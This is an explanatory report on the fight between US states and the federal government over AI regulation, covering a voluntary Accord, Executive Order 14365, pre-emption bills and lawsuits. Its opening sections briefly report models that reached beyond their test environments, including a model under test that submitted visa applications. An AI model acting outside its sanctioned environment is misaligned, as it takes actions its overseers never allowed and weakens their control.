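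Under the Accord, the companies are supposed to have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The Accord also goes further than the state laws by asking companies to make sure their models don't break into other systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. California requires companies to report such incidents only in narrow circumstances, and its law doesn't directly forbid releasing a model with weak controls. But the Accord's auditors report to the company's board, while Illinois will make developers publish a redacted version of the audit.

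A company that leaves the Accord breaks no law and pays no fine. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the agreement's message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Leaving the Accord could still have consequences for a company. The administration has shown that it can stop sales of a model, and few companies would want to anger it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also, in principle, treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The state laws that the administration opposes may provide a more reliable penalty. If a company includes its Accord commitments in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, California can fine it for breaking them.

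Voluntary promises have led to binding rules before. Biden's 2023 executive order built on commitments from leading AI companies, and the Accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

For now, the White House task force that oversees the Accord issues its own instructions. In October it told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force formally adopted its charter only a few days later (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). "Rogue behavior" covers far more than the incidents companies must report to California, but Congress has passed no law that punishes a developer for failing to report it.

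### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried twice to block state AI laws by attaching a ban to bills that had to pass for other reasons. They first proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in that summer's tax and spending bill. The House passed a version in May, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

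Fewer senators opposed pre-emption in principle than the 99 who voted to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators who supported pre-emption had little reason to go on record for it. The vote shows only that supporters could not hold a majority that week.

Republicans began their second attempt to pre-empt state AI laws in November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were again circulating pre-emption language, which they tried to add to the annual defense bill. The attempt failed in early December, according to the Los Angeles news outlet LAist. McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) attributes Trump's executive order to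 these failures, after which the administration chose to act alone instead of waiting for Congress.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups. It names only one state law, Colorado's. It told federal officials to do several things:

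- The attorney general would create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on the list would lose certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
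- The FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

Much of this depends on the Commerce Department's list. A state loses broadband money only if the department puts it on the list, and the FCC's deadline is counted from the date the list is published. The department was due to publish it by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

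The order also called for a proposal for a federal law that would not override state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. These exceptions do not include frontier safety laws.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

An executive order cannot override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a valid agency rule issued under authority from Congress. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that a president's preference does not meet this requirement. Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* made the same point about an early version of the December order. A California company that stopped publishing its safety framework because of the order would still be breaking California law.

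An order can tell federal lawyers to sue, tell agencies to use their existing powers, and threaten a state's funding. The broadband condition covers one program, but the order asks all agencies to look for other grants they could restrict. Those grants could be worth billions of dollars, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the grant's purpose, and an agency generally can't add conditions that Congress didn't authorize. A state that could win in court on those grounds might still weaken its law rather than wait years for its money.

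The legal arguments against the state laws themselves vary a good deal in strength.

**Interstate commerce.** The dormant commerce clause doctrine bars states from unduly burdening trade with other states, even where Congress has passed no law. The Center for American Progress traces the order's argument based on this doctrine to Andreessen Horowitz, which had made it three months earlier. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court explained that the core of the doctrine is a ban on discrimination against out-of-state businesses. State AI laws apply the same rules to local and outside companies, as even an article in the conservative Daily Signal, *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge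 Too Far*, acknowledges. LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that the main state laws on frontier AI would probably survive a challenge under the doctrine.

The Harvard Law Review essay adds that courts increasingly recognize that technology companies can adapt their products to each state. This defends a privacy law better than a frontier AI law, because a developer can't confine a safety assessment to one state. Opponents' best argument in court is that one large state's law has national reach, which is also why supporters of regulation value it so much. That argument is still not very strong after *Ross*, in which pork producers lost despite a similar complaint that they couldn't run their farms by two sets of rules.

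**Conflict with existing federal law.** Congress hasn't regulated frontier models, so a state frontier law has little federal law to conflict with. The FCC and FTC would have to draw any power to override state laws from statutes written mainly to regulate communications companies and dishonest sales practices.

The December order singles out laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A First Amendment challenge may be the most serious threat to the frontier laws, which consist largely of disclosure requirements. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The judges objected that the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A description of how a company tests for weapons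 knowledge is more factual, but a company could argue that what counts as a "catastrophic risk" is also a matter of opinion.

LawAI notes in a separate commentary that the order lets the task force use any other argument. The Justice Department used such an argument in its first major case.

### The lawsuits so far

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). In April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. It mainly alleged that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument unrelated to interstate commerce (Justice Department, 2026). The state required companies to prevent unintentional discrimination by their systems, but it exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

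Colorado replaced the law three weeks later, before any court had ruled on that argument. Even if the argument had fully succeeded, it would have done little to threaten SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which contain no rules on discrimination. Federal officials continued to attack the old Colorado law. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicted with federal regulation. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question.

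xAI's other major challenge of 2026 concerned a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported the company there too, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mostly to timing, because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and then asked for help three days before the law took effect. The company also failed to show that it would suffer irreparable harm. It has appealed. Because the judge relied on delay, the ruling says little about whether the law is constitutional.

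Neither law is a frontier law, so a year after the December order, the federal campaign has produced no ruling on the type of state law that most concerns the largest developers. Lawsuits can still influence legislators who want to avoid them, as may have happened in Colorado.

### The 2026 bills and the new Congress

A statute would settle most of these questions. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft also aimed to write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt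 state laws for 3 years*), which would make them harder for a later president to end.

This draft was a more serious offer than the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. But a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

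Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) calls this narrower than the administration's actions, because states could keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and rules on their own purchases. The bill is still broad for frontier AI laws, since transparency, audits and incident reports are most of what California, New York and Illinois require. The word "new" might protect existing duties, but the bill would at least stop states from adding to them.

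Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. On November 19, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption," under which the federal rule sets a minimum. States could keep laws that protect the public better than the bill does, but the bill would override weaker ones.

Deciding which law is more protective won't always be easy. Suppose the federal rule requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $500,000. California allows 15 days but can fine a company $1 million. If courts compare the laws one provision at a time, California would have to accept the federal deadline but could keep its higher fine. If courts compare the laws as a whole, someone would have to decide whether the faster report or the larger fine protects people more.

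From January, Democrats have the votes to stop a Republican pre-emption bill, but they can't pass a strict federal law on their own, because Trump can veto it and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes this will push both parties toward light rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and two colleagues (2026) expect differing state laws to continue but also see a chance of a federal standard. The most likely result may be that Congress passes nothing important, leaving the state laws in place.

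The states' position is weaker over a longer period, because opponents can keep trying to pre-empt their laws and need to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance and the attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 40 percent chance of at least one success. At 10 percent each, the figure is 65 percent. Supporters of state laws could later try to reverse a pre-emption statute, but they would then have to get their own bill through both chambers of Congress.

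### One national rule or many

Industry and the administration most often object to the cost of state AI laws, but this objection applies less to frontier laws than to others. California exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties, so start-ups avoid most of the burden. Complying with similar rules in three states also costs less than three times as much as complying in one. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. Costs would rise much faster if states began to require different things, such as audits under incompatible standards. Companies can reasonably want Congress to act before that happens.

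Supporters of federal preemption have a stronger argument about who should decide. If California sets the rules for releasing a model nationwide, Texans have to live with the choices of legislators they can't vote out. Congress is the only legislature elected by voters in both states.

National expertise also matters, because federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that no state office can see. In June the federal government could examine two powerful models and insist on better security, while New York's oversight office did not announce its first full-time employee until September. This is a reason for the federal government to test models, but it doesn't explain why a state should be unable to require companies to publish their safety plans.

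State officials and safety groups reply that Congress has had years to write a national rule without doing so, and that until it does, barring state laws means having no binding law at all. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal step since December 2025, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without Congress.

They also worry about relying on a single government. A president revoked the 2023 order for the whole country with one signature. No single election or lawsuit could end the laws of California, New York and Illinois, except through pre-emption. When several states regulate, lawmakers can also see whether a measure like Illinois's audits works before requiring it everywhere.

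The two sides' positions are partly compatible. A federal minimum that let states set stricter rules would give the country a common standard and keep state law as a backup if federal enforcement fails. Companies would benefit less from it, since the strictest large state could still determine how they develop their models.

### Comparing the state and federal records

| Test | States | Federal government |
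|---|---|---|
| Becomes law | California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws; California's first bill was vetoed | No frontier statute; two main executive orders and a voluntary Accord |
| Keeps its substance | California dropped audits and New York cut its fines by 90 percent; Illinois kept its audits | The 2023 order kept its reporting duty; the 2026 order's review period fell from 90 days in draft to 30 |
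| Stays in force | All three frontier laws are still on the books; Colorado replaced its broader AI law before it started | Trump revoked the 2023 order after less than 15 months; the Accord is about two months old |
| Is enforced | No well-known penalty so far; New York and Illinois have not yet started | Agencies collected reports in 2024 and used export controls in 2026; the Accord has no penalties |

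States have been better than the federal government at passing AI laws and keeping them in force, but the federal government has done more to make companies act, mostly by using powers that predate AI rules.

The cases are few, and the state laws aren't independent. New York copied California's text and Illinois built on both, so the three laws may survive or fail together. Even if they were independent, their survival would prove little, because if each had faced a 60 percent chance of repeal by now, all three would still have survived about 6 percent of the time. The evidence on whether federal rules stay in force comes mainly from one order, which a president of the other party revoked on his first day in office.

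The state laws have not yet faced that kind of change. Democrats governed all three states when the laws passed and have governed them since. Newsom signed SB 53, the oldest of the laws, on September 29, 2025, so it will not have lasted as long as the 2023 order did until December 21, 2026.
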